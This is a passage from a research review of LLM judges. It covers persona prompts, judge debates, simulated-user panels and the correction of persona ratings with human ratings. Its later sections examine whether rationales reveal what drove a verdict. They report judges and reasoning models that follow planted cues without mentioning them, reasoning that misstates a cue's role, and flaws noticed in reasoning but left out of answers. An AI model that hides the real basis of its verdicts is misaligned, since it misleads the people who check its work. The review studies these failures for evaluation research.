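These splits are approximate because the published figures are averages over six judges. If one judge marks half a point too high and another half a point too low, their average bias is zero even though both are biased. When the judges' squared errors are averaged instead of their RMSEs, the strict role's extra error on essays is 0.61, compared with 0.53 in the table. The strict role also affected individual judges very differently. GPT-4o-mini's RMSE on essays more than doubled, from 0.518 to 1.199, while Gemma 3 4B's rose only from 0.599 to 0.622. On summaries, the strict role slightly lowered Gemma 3 12B's RMSE, from 0.575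 to 0.554.

A developer with some human-scored essays could correct most of the error caused by the strict role by adding about 0.75 to every score. The strict judge's RMSE would then be about 0.62, compared with about 0.63 for the neutral judge after the same kind of correction. So on essays, the strict role mainly shifted the scores and didn't make the judge noticeably better or worse at marking. On summaries, the strict judge would still be slightly worse after correction, with an RMSE of about 0.64 compared with 0.59 for the neutral judge. The strict role had no statistically significant effect on the rankings in either task.

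### Whether strictness is stronger than leniency

Song and colleagues report that the strict role lowered scores by 0.754 on essays and 0.613 on summaries, while the lenient role raised essay scores by 0.086 and lowered summary scores by 0.057. They conclude that leniency has about a tenth of the effect of strictness.

However, they measured these shifts from the human scores, not from the neutral judge's scores. The neutral judge already marked too low, so a lenient role had to close that gap before its shift could become positive. Measured from the neutral judge, the effects are:

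| Task | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | −0.612 | +0.227 |
| Summaries | −0.263 | +0.293 |

Strictness still had 2.7 times the effect of leniency on essays, but leniency had a slightly larger effect on summaries. The neutral prompt for summaries already contained strict wording, which may have reduced the measured effect of strictness. When two judges used a balanced prompt without that wording and discussed their scores, they averaged 3.964, close to the single judge's 3.935. The wording may therefore have mattered little, although the discussion could also have changed the scores.

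The lenient role reduced RMSE on both tasks because the human raters were generous, especially with summaries, so raising the scores brought them closer to the human average. With harsher human raters, the same role could have increased the error. The lenient judges' rankings also agreed slightly less with human rankings.

### What expert personas change in models that answer questions

The following four studies tested expert personas on models that answer questions or classify patients, so their results apply to judges only indirectly.

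*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger et al., 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks with checkable answers. Expert personas improved accuracy or did not change it significantly on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and type of persona. Llama-3.1-70B benefited most. When it played an expert in a field close to each question, such as ancient history, it improved on 37 percent of the tasks and got significantly worse on none. More specialised personas were not always better. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22 percent of the tasks and better on half as many when it played experts in very narrow topics, such as Minoan civilisation.

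Irrelevant persona details could lower accuracy by more than expert personas raised it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models a name or a favourite colour, and accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Their measure takes the worst result from a group of irrelevant personas, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but chance alone would not produce a drop that large. They tried several ways to make the models ignore such details, but these worked only for the largest models. Developers who give a judge a name and a backstory should therefore check that these details don't make it less accurate.

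Expert personas affect the style of open-ended answers more clearly than their accuracy. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used prompts for 38 expert roles and had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, without being given the prompts that produced them. In one condition, a search method and a second model chose the best role for each question.

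| Quality | No role | General expert | Role chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Expertise depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Reported average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

The average hardly changed because gains in depth offset losses in clarity. The loss of clarity is unsurprising, since Xiao and colleagues designed the role prompts to encourage professional terminology. The chosen role scored slightly higher than no role on questions that asked for advice (4.403 against 4.376) and lower on questions that asked for an explanation (4.319 against 4.435).

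The answers written in a chosen role were also much longer, so length bias may explain some of the gain in depth. This study did not adjust for length.

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which a user had assigned a role, and created a version of each without the role. Eight models answered both versions, and an LLM judge checked the answers against the same list of points. With the role, the score for expert depth rose by 18 to 20 percent of the scale for the four Qwen3.5 models and by 8 percent for GPT-5.4, but did not improve for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Overall, the gain remained after the researchers accounted for length.

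In one example, a user wanted Python code for predicting sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction system. When the user added "as a data scientist", the model addressed the small number of sepsis cases in the data and warned that giving a lot of fluid, a standard sepsis treatment, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The role led the model to use relevant knowledge it already had.

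The same roles made all eight models worse at following explicit instructions, such as writing an exact number of sentences or avoiding certain words. A program checked whether they followed these instructions, so a judge's taste could not have influenced the result. The share of answers that followed every instruction fell by 17 to 30 percentage points, and adjusting for length made almost no difference. The models also tended to include slightly more unsupported statistics and names, but that increase disappeared after adjusting for length, because longer answers gave them more opportunities to add such details.

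These findings suggest that an expert persona could make a judge's reasons more detailed without making its verdict more accurate. It could also make the judge less likely to follow its rubric, which is a list of instructions. Researchers would need to test both risks directly on judges.

### When an expert persona works like a stance

Triage is closer to judging because the model reads a case and assigns a label. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical language models whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department (ED). The cases included 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode) and 201 patients with less urgent symptoms. The conditions differed only in a sentence such as "You are an ED physician".

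The emergency roles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points in the emergency cases but lowered it by about 10 points in the less urgent ones. Abdullahi and colleagues also found that the medical roles made models up to 21 percentage points more likely to recommend emergency care. A general tendency to choose "emergency" could explain much of this pattern without any improvement in medical judgment.

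Suppose a model recommends emergency care for 60 of 100 patients who need it and 20 of 100 who don't, and an expert persona raises these numbers to 80 and 40. Accuracy rises by 20 points in the first group and falls by 20 in the second, and the model is no better at telling the groups apart. Like a stance persona, the expert persona has made the model more likely to recommend emergency care in both groups, but a test containing mostly emergencies would make this look like added expertise.

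Telling the models to be a bold or a cautious emergency physician had less predictable effects. HuatuoGPT-72B recommended emergency care in 72 percent of cases when told to be cautious and 69 percent when told to be bold. For MedGemma-27B the order reversed, with 85 percent when cautious and 87 percent when bold. "Cautious" could mean sending more patients to hospital or hesitating before making a serious recommendation. A rule such as "when in doubt, choose emergency care" would be less ambiguous.

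Abdullahi and colleagues also examined whether LLM judges and doctors prefer answers written in a medical role. On patient safety questions, the LLM judges ranked these answers higher on average. Three clinicians then compared pairs of answers, and when they were at least 50 percent confident, they chose the medical role's answer 77.5 percent of the time. The researchers take this as support for the LLM judges.

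The selection of pairs undermines that conclusion. The sample consisted of 25 pairs in which all the LLM judges had preferred a medical role and 25 in which all had preferred a non-medical one. If the clinicians had always agreed with the judges, they would have chosen the medical role about half the time, unless they were confident much more often in one group than in the other. The clinicians probably favoured the medical roles more than the judges did, so the result provides little evidence that the judges can recognise safe advice.

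### When judges with different roles debate

Developers can give several judges different roles and combine their verdicts. Different roles might lead judges to notice different faults, whereas copies of one judge may repeat the same mistake. ChatEval, an early system from 2024, had judges with personas debate the quality of open-ended text. Laddha and colleagues cite it as evidence that debate can help evaluate such text.

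Song and colleagues got worse results when they paired a strict judge with a lenient one. Both judges scored each text independently, then exchanged scores and reasons over four rounds, in which they could revise their scores. The researchers averaged the final scores. For comparison, they ran the same debate between two neutral judges, and a strict–lenient debate in which the judges could see each other's reasons but not their scores.

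| Judges | Essays: mean | RMSE | Spearman | Summaries: mean | RMSE | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 3.345 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.935 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.249 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.964 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient | 2.900 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.831 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict and lenient, scores hidden | 2.767 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 3.667 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

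The strict judge had more influence on the debate than the lenient one. The average essay score after the debate was 2.90, below the midpoint of about 3.15 between the scores that the two roles produced alone. On summaries, the score after the debate was 3.83, compared with a midpoint of 3.95.

The debate instructions may explain part of the strict judge's advantage. For essays, they allowed the strict judge to raise scores it had set too low, but required the lenient judge to lower scores it had given without evidence. For summaries, the two instructions were equally firm, and the strict judge's advantage was about half as large. Criticism may also be more persuasive than praise in these debates, because a judge can point to a bad sentence more easily than it can prove that an essay has no serious flaws.

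Agreement between the judges did not mean they were accurate. The two copies of Qwen3.5-9B started one point apart on essays and nearly agreed after one round, but their scores were far below the human ones. Hiding the scores left the judges further apart and increased the error, so they were not simply copying each other.

Song and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the unequal roles rather than to the debate itself. This is convincing for the score level but less so for the ranking of essays, because two neutral judges also ranked them less accurately after a debate. Spearman correlation fell by 0.053 for the neutral pair and by 0.080 for the strict–lenient pair, so the drop was about two thirds as large even without a difference in roles.

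Debates without personas also reduced accuracy in SLMJury. Three judges independently decided whether answers were right or wrong, then criticised each other's reasoning for up to five rounds. Each group consisted of either different models or copies of one model with different amounts of randomness. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.04 percent, while one copy alone scored 87.81 percent. A group that combined Qwen3-4B with two weaker judges scored 84.52 percent.

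Laddha and colleagues found that the damage occurred when the Qwen3-4B copies disagreed at first. In 35 to 40 percent of those cases, incorrect arguments led a judge that had been right to change its verdict. Simple majority voting avoided this problem, but the best jury of three scored 89.61 percent, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. The gain was small because the strongest judges tended to make the same mistakes.

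### Panels of simulated users

Strict and lenient judges differ in how severely they mark, whereas panels of simulated users aim to represent people who want different things. In *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built such a panel to rate screenshots of AI-generated websites and apps on five qualities, including usability and how much control the user has.

The study created 1,000 personas that varied in personality, age, job and technical skill. Each came with questions and answers about its preferences. For each design request, five personas rated the screenshots separately, read each other's ratings and reasons, and revised their scores. The final score gave somewhat more weight to personas with relevant experience.

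Claude Opus 4.6 played every persona and also served as the single judge for comparison. The researchers compared each method with the average of five human ratings per screenshot, over 7,000 screenshots.

| Method | Correlation with human scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.716 | 0.435 |
| Five differently worded prompts, averaged | 0.789 | 0.277 |
| Five personas without the questions and answers | 0.811 | 0.196 |
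| Five personas with the questions and answers | 0.891 | 0.121 |
| The same, with discussion and weighting | 0.922 | 0.110 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that averaging several prompts explains only about a third of the improvement. That is true of the correlation, but averaging explains nearly half of the reduction in error. Personas without the questions and answers added 0.022 to the correlation, while the questions and answers added 0.080. A model can justify almost any score from a description such as "low agreeableness", but a stated preference limits which scores are plausible.

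The researchers call these answers "evidence", but they come from synthetic personas, not real users. The answers may help by reminding the model what to look for in each of the five qualities. To test whether the personas matter, one could give five judges similar notes but no personality or job description. If those judges did as well, developers could leave out the personas.

Discussion and weighting brought a further small improvement, unlike the debates between strict and lenient judges. The personas in this discussion did not have opposite instructions about severity, and they fully agreed afterwards in only 42.6 percent of cases. The test removed discussion and weighting together, so the gain could come from either.

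The panel's ratings also suggested that some groups of users would rank the models differently. Personas with high and low technical skill ranked the 14 models similarly overall (Spearman correlation 0.846) but agreed less about which models gave users enough control (0.70). This comparison used only simulated ratings, so researchers would have to compare human raters with different levels of technical skill to show that real people differ in this way.

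### Correcting demographic personas with human ratings

Demographic personas are useful if they can predict the ratings of people a developer can't easily recruit. For example, a company whose paid raters are mostly young might want to know how safe older users consider its chatbot. Instead of relying on the ratings it has, it could ask a judge to answer as an older person, but the judge might be wrong about what older people think.

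Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine the two sources. Their method starts with a model that predicts human ratings from the rater's characteristics, the content and the persona's rating. It then uses the available human ratings to correct the predictions:

estimate = average of μ over the target users + average of α × (Y − μ) over the raters

Here μ is the predicted rating and Y is the rating a person gave. The weight α makes the raters resemble the target users. For each type of person and content, α is its frequency among the target users divided by its frequency in the rating study, then divided by the chance that such a person completes the rating. If someone doesn't complete it, α is 0.

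Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 50, but 80 percent of the raters are. Everyone completes the task. The persona's ratings are accurate for younger people but one point too high for older people, and the prediction has the same error.

| Age | Share of users | Share of raters | Actual average rating | Predicted rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 80% | 4 | 4 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
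| 50 and over | 50% | 20% | 2 | 3 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |

The correct average for the users is 3. The raters' average is 3.6 because too many of them are young, and the average prediction is 3.5 because the persona is wrong about older people. The correction is 0.8 × 0.625 × (4 − 4) + 0.2 × 2.5 × (2 − 3) = −0.5. Adding this to the average prediction of 3.5 gives the correct average of 3.

The method is called doubly robust because it needs only one of its two parts, the predictions or the weights, to be good enough. In the example, the weights were right and corrected a bad prediction. If the predictions had been right, the differences between Y and μ would have averaged zero, so even bad weights would not have biased the estimate. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. With the bad predictions above and a weight of 1 for everyone, the estimate would be 3.3.

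A developer has to estimate both parts from data. Guerdan and colleagues split the human ratings into several groups and correct each group with models trained on the others, because a model that had memorised the ratings it was correcting would look more accurate than it is. They also calculate a confidence interval, which a company needs to judge how far to trust the result.

A method that combines AI persona ratings with human ratings was tested on simulated ratings and on partly simulated data from two collections of human judgments about AI conversations. Averaging only the persona ratings or only the human ratings did not give reliable confidence intervals. The combined method was less biased, and its intervals remained reliable under more severe sampling problems than earlier methods for combining human and AI ratings could handle.

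The correction still depends on the data the company collects about its raters. It assumes that raters and users with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike. If older raters who take paid surveys are more comfortable with technology than older users in general, and the company records only age, the estimate will be biased. The study also needs some older raters, because weighting can't make up for a group that is missing entirely.

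Even when these conditions hold, the method corrects the average of many ratings, not individual verdicts. A company could use it to estimate how safe older users find its chatbot overall. But if it used the persona's score for each answer as a training reward, the persona's mistakes would enter the training uncorrected.

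## Whether the stated reasons are the real reasons

An expert persona may make a judge's stated reasons more detailed, but the added detail doesn't mean those reasons decided the verdict. Whether they did is harder to check than accuracy, because there is no answer key for what happened inside the model. Experimenters therefore introduce a known influence on the verdict and check whether the rationale mentions it.

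### Planting a cue

The experimenter labels each of two answers with a detail that should not affect the verdict, such as a date. The judge picks an answer and explains its choice. The experimenter then swaps only the labels and asks again. If the choice changes, the labels caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention them.

The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label.

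Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o with 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations that Reddit users wrote for lay readers. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 pairs when that answer was labelled as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer in 42 pairs, a shift of 30 percentage points. None of its rationales mentioned the dates, so the acknowledgment rate is 0.

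The reported shift is a difference between two totals, so it may understate how many verdicts changed. If 35 verdicts had moved toward the newer label and 5 away from it, the shift would still be 30, even though 40 verdicts had changed. For the same reason, a shift near zero does not prove that the labels had no effect.

The acknowledgment rate covers every rationale, including those for pairs where the label made no difference. If labels decide 30 of 100 pairs, a judge that always disclosed their influence would mention them only in those pairs, for a rate of 30 percent. When labels decided at least 30 pairs, a rate of zero still means the rationales left out the deciding factor in every one of them. A rate of 57 percent is harder to interpret, because the mentions may not come in the pairs where the label mattered.

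### Labels for date, author and education

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. It used 100 pairs from ELI5 and 100 from LitBench, a set of short creative texts. The table shows the LitBench results, with shifts in percentage points and mentions in percent. A positive shift favours the newer text, the human author over a language model, or the educated author.

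| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Human author: shift | Human author: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 45 | 1.5 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

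Two judges mentioned the date more often in their rationales for the factual answers in ELI5. Qwen3-235B did so in 57 percent of its rationales and Gemma 3 27B in 46 percent. Their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points, so mentioning a cue does not remove its effect. The dates biased GPT-4o and Qwen about equally, but only Qwen's rationales gave readers a chance to notice the bias.

A model can also mention a factor that has little effect on its verdict. Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its ELI5 rationales, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points.

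Labelling an answer as the work of a human expert is like giving an expert persona to the answer's author instead of the judge. When one ELI5 answer was labelled as coming from an unknown source, labelling the other as a human expert's work shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points, compared with 7 points for an ordinary human author. GPT-4o never mentioned either label. The prompt also told GPT-4o that it was an expert evaluator, but the labels still affected its verdicts. These figures come from one judge and 100 pairs. They appear in both papers, as do most of GPT-4o's other results, so the later paper does not independently confirm the findings for this judge.

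Some of these labels are arguably relevant, since an explanation of genetics from 1950 may be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right about a technical question. This reason for using a label is much weaker for stories, where the average shift across all labels was larger (23 points, against 18 on ELI5) and judges mentioned the labels less often (2 percent, against 10). Even when a judge has a good reason to use a label, a faithful rationale should include the label's influence.

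The prompt probably made the judge less likely to mention the label. It asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better, which invites comments on the response rather than its label. It also put the verdict before the explanation, so the judge had already given its verdict when it wrote its reasons. The two studies therefore do not show what a longer rationale, or one written before the verdict, would reveal.

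Marioriyad and colleagues also suggest that open-weight judges are more transparent than closed ones. Gemma and Qwen support this, but Llama, which is also open-weight, rarely mentioned the labels.

A planted cue can expose only a bias that someone thought to test for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for other biases. Language models propose features that might influence a decision, and the system varies each one in the input and reports those that change the outcome but seldom appear in the tested model's reasoning. This would suit judges well, because real answers differ in many ways at once and an experimenter can't guess them all.

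### Whether silence means unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a cue that influenced the model's answer does not prove an explanation unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, and a few sentences can only summarise it. The explanation may be incomplete but accurate in what it does include.

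Their experiments concern question answering. For example, they told three small models that a Stanford professor favoured an answer that looked wrong, then examined cases where the model switched to it. The usual test counts an explanation as unfaithful if it does not mention the hint, and by that test at least 80 percent were unfaithful. The language model that checked for mentions was unreliable (36 percent precision and 31 percent recall), but the main findings held when the researchers kept only explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

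Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the models could mention the hint by sampling many explanations for each question and calculating the chance that at least one explanation mentioned it. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B after 16 samples, but stayed below 50 percent for the other two models. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks, the chance hardly rose with more samples.

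Zaman and Srivastava describe this as a larger budget for explanation, but they took more samples, not longer ones. The rise also follows from simple arithmetic. If each explanation has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87^16, or 89 percent. Someone reading a single explanation would still find the hint missing 87 percent of the time. They argue that the flat results for the other hints rule out luck, but a very low chance per sample would also produce a nearly flat line.

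Their stronger evidence concerns whether the explanation affects the answer at all. They take an explanation that the model wrote after seeing the hint, remove the hint from the question, and measure how far the explanation alone moves the model:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the explanation written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the original explanation)

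If the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original explanation and 0.45 with the other one, the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor hint, the effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the explanations never mentioned the hint. The explanations therefore helped determine the answers and were not just added after the model had decided.

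This is a good reply to the claim that such reasoning is irrelevant to the answer, but it gives little reassurance to someone checking the reasoning. A hint can work by leading the model to write a one-sided argument for the hinted answer. The model then gives that answer because of the argument, but the reader still can't tell that a hint prompted it to argue that way.

The reply applies only partly to judges. In the label experiments, the prompt put the choice before the explanation. If the judge followed that order, the label could not have influenced the verdict through the explanation. The point about incompleteness does apply, since a brief rationale has to leave things out. But a label that decides 30 verdicts in 100 is one of the most useful things the rationale could mention. A reader who sees only comments about clarity will look for the error in the wrong place.

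Researchers could run the same kind of test on judges that write their reasons first. A judge would take notes with the labels visible, then decide from those notes after the labels were removed. If the verdicts still followed the labels, the notes must have carried the bias.

### Fixing the evidence before the preference

A judge that has to record its evidence before it chooses has less freedom to invent reasons afterwards. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three ways of judging two summaries of a document. In the direct protocol, the judge gave a verdict and then two to four sentences of explanation. The structured protocol added an instruction to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

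1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the same four criteria and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no scores and no verdict, and it cannot change the notes later.
2. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The protocol combines the scores, normally with equal weights, into a ranking. The judge justifies the result in one sentence that refers to the notes.

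For example, one summary might score 4, 5, 3 and 4, and the other 4, 3, 4 and 4. The first wins, 4.0 to 3.75 on average, and a reader can trace its advantage to the note on completeness.

Five small judge models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, used all three protocols. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so a tie was the right verdict. Without labels, the judges almost never declared a tie under the direct protocol, but did so in about 71 to 84 percent of cases under the structured protocol and 82 to 94 percent under Proof-Before-Preference.

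The researchers then labelled the summaries as the work of a language model or of an older summarising program. The judges first saw the wrong labels and gave a verdict, and then saw the correct ones.

| Judge | Direct: verdict changed (%) | Structured: changed (%) | Proof-Before-Preference: changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
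| Qwen2.5 7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr 7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

Padding also had less effect under Proof-Before-Preference, in which judges fix their evidence before choosing a summary. Adding redundant text to one summary made judges more likely to prefer it by 4 to 11 percentage points under the direct protocol, 9 to 14 under the structured protocol, and at most 2 under Proof-Before-Preference. Judges using the structured protocol also gave the most explanations that matched the cue, for instance by praising padding as detail.

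The structured protocol may have done badly because it imposed little structure. Its output template, like the direct one, put the verdict before the explanation, so a judge could follow it without first writing about the criteria. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of locking the notes from the effect of writing them before the verdict. Proof-Before-Preference also required quotations and numerical scores, either of which may have helped.

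When a tie is always correct, these tests measure only invariance. The protocol also needs testing on pairs where one summary is clearly better, to show that it doesn't make judges miss real differences. Locking the notes doesn't guarantee that they are unbiased, because the labels are in the prompt while the judge writes the notes. Tapwal and colleagues accept that resisting cues is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. They give no confidence intervals and tested only summaries.

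The paper reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 even when the verdict stayed the same, with change measured as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2. This is hard to accept as stated, because it would require similarities of about −0.5 to −0.6, meaning the two explanations were close to opposites. Two comments on the same pair of summaries are unlikely to differ that much. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

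### Whether longer reasoning reveals more

A model that writes more has more room to mention a cue, but also to build a case that conceals it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were considerably more faithful than models that do not reason at length. That comparison used only one type of hint, an appeal to a user's or expert's opinion. Reasoning models also differ from others in their training, as well as in how much they write.

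Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied length more directly in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three reasoning models to write less, using a fixed token limit, a target length in the prompt, or a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. With three target lengths, this gave 15 shortened versions to compare with the originals.

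Their measure of faithfulness is whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Other language models played the observer:

gain = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers correctly predict 70 percent of the answers without the reasoning and 79 percent with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 percent. By the same measure, a judge's rationale that credits accuracy should help a reader predict the judge's verdict on a similar pair.

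The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions, but length was not the main cause. Changes in the gain tracked changes in the model's consistency (correlation 0.87) much more closely than changes in length (0.46). One version of Qwen3-8B wrote 65 percent less than the original, yet its gain rose from 29.8 to 33.1 percent. A version of Olmo3-7B wrote nearly three times as much as that Qwen version, but its gain was 18 points lower than the original Olmo3-7B's.

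In a set of diabetes predictions, Olmo3-7B's stated reasons stopped being a good guide to its answers because the answers became inconsistent. The original model based its answers mainly on the patient's glucose level and said so. After training with a medium length target, its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Its gain on these questions fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent.

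Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted cues and asked another model to detect their influence from the reasoning alone. They scored detection from 0 to 1, and a high score required catching influenced answers while raising few false alarms. When the cue was the user's own opinion, even reasoning that was 70 percent shorter usually revealed it, since mentioning that a user leans left takes only one sentence. No version scored more than 0.08 below its original.

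Results were less reassuring on medical questions, where the cue was a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" and A was wrong. At the shortest target, 512 tokens, detection fell by more than 0.2 in all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The drop was more closely related to how far training had shortened a model's reasoning from its usual length than to the absolute length. Olmo3-7B at its shortest target wrote more than one of the shortened Qwen3-8B versions, but it scored 0.49 and the Qwen3-8B version scored 0.83.

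The shortened models obscured the cue's role in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped using the cue in its reasoning, so the detector judged that the model had ignored it in 40 percent of the answers that followed the cue, up from 6 percent. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreeing with its own medical argument, in 37 percent of cases, up from 11 percent. Counting mentions would classify this second kind of reasoning as an acknowledgment, even though it misstates the cue's role.

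These models were answering questions, and the training changed their private reasoning, not an explanation for a reader. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations for readers in a setting where fixed rules made the decision, so the true reasons were known. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either was enough to disqualify them. Gemma 4 12B's explanation mentioned only the assets. This was true, but if the family reduced their assets and reapplied, they would be refused again because they owned the home.

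Arunkumar V measured how often changing the facts in an explanation could reverse the decision. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. In three of the smaller models, addressing the explanation to the applicant instead changed that rate by only −3 to +4 percentage points, but removing the length limit as well added 10 to 25 points.

Explicitly asking for every applicable rule worked even better. Ten of 11 small models did better when asked for the rules than when asked to write the applicant an explanation of any length, by 16 points on average. The explanations listed more facts (an average of 4.6, compared with 3.3), but for ten of the 11 models a smaller share of those facts were real reasons for the refusal.

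A judge's rationale could fail in the same way if it names only one of an answer's two serious faults. Checking whether the stated reason is correct would not reveal the omission. When Arunkumar V asked three LLM judges whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, they rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations at least 4 out of 5, and these ratings were a poor guide to which explanations would help the applicant. However, the experiment measures completeness, and a judge has no written rules that fully determine its verdict. Its rationale could therefore list every fault in the answer and still omit the influence of a length bias or an expert label.

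### Faults that never reach the answer

Reasoning models produce both reasoning and a visible answer, and the answer may leave out things that the reasoning contains. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which the model's answer matched the hint. In 55.4 percent of these cases, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. Both contained such words in 32.4 percent of cases, neither did in 11.8 percent, and only the answer did in 0.5 percent.

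Models varied widely in how often they mentioned a hint in their reasoning but not in their answer. GPT-OSS-120B used the hint's words in 93 percent of its reasoning traces but in none of its 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared only in the reasoning in 19.6 percent of cases. When models followed a professor's opinion, they openly cited it in 58.8 percent of cases, but they were more likely to leave out that they had used leaked information.

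Young's method probably exaggerates the gap. The search terms include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning than in a short answer. Young also counts every answer that matches the hint as influenced by it, though some may be mistakes the model would have made anyway.

RPCBench is closer to criticism, because it tests whether models point out a flaw in a user's request. Chen and colleagues had three LLM judges examine each model's reasoning and final answer separately. Across seven models, 26.9 percent of the flaws that a model noticed while reasoning were missing from its answer. The rate ranged from 19.9 percent for GPT-5.5 to 30.8 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

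| Type of flaw | Detected in the reasoning but missing from the answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Necessary information is missing | 73.2 |
| The request contradicts itself or the evidence | 22.7 |
| The request exceeds what the system can or should do | 19.2 |
| The available data cannot support the request | 12.5 |

The researchers call this critique suppression, but the models may often have had a harmless reason to stay silent. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks which of two weight benches can support their weight and plates, without saying how much these weigh. Only one bench has a documented limit, of 600 pounds. A model could notice that the user's total is missing, decide that this bench is the safer choice and recommend it without mentioning the gap. That is a reasonable way to help a shopper, but someone reading a critique would want to know about the missing information.

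The gap between reasoning and answer was also widest after the longest reasoning. While reasoning, models detected the flaw about as often in the tenth of responses with the longest reasoning (70.2 percent) as in the tenth with the shortest (69.5 percent), but in the longest tenth they reported far fewer flaws in their answers. The output limit and harder requests may explain part of this, as with the benchmark's other results on reasoning length.

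## How length, confidence and format affect the person who checks

A rationale that leaves out the real reasons for a verdict can still be useful if it helps a person notice that the verdict is wrong. Most trials of whether rationales help in this way have tested people on question answering, fact-checking or peer review, so their results apply to LLM judges and critics only by analogy.

### Trust and discrimination

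A rationale can raise trust, meaning the reader accepts more verdicts, both right and wrong. It can also improve discrimination, the reader's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. In the invented example below, trust rises while discrimination stays the same. A person checks 100 verdicts, 70 of them right, with either short or long rationales.

| | Short rationales | Long rationales |
|---|---|---|
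| Right verdicts accepted (of 70) | 42 | 56 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 30) | 12 | 18 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 60 | 68 |

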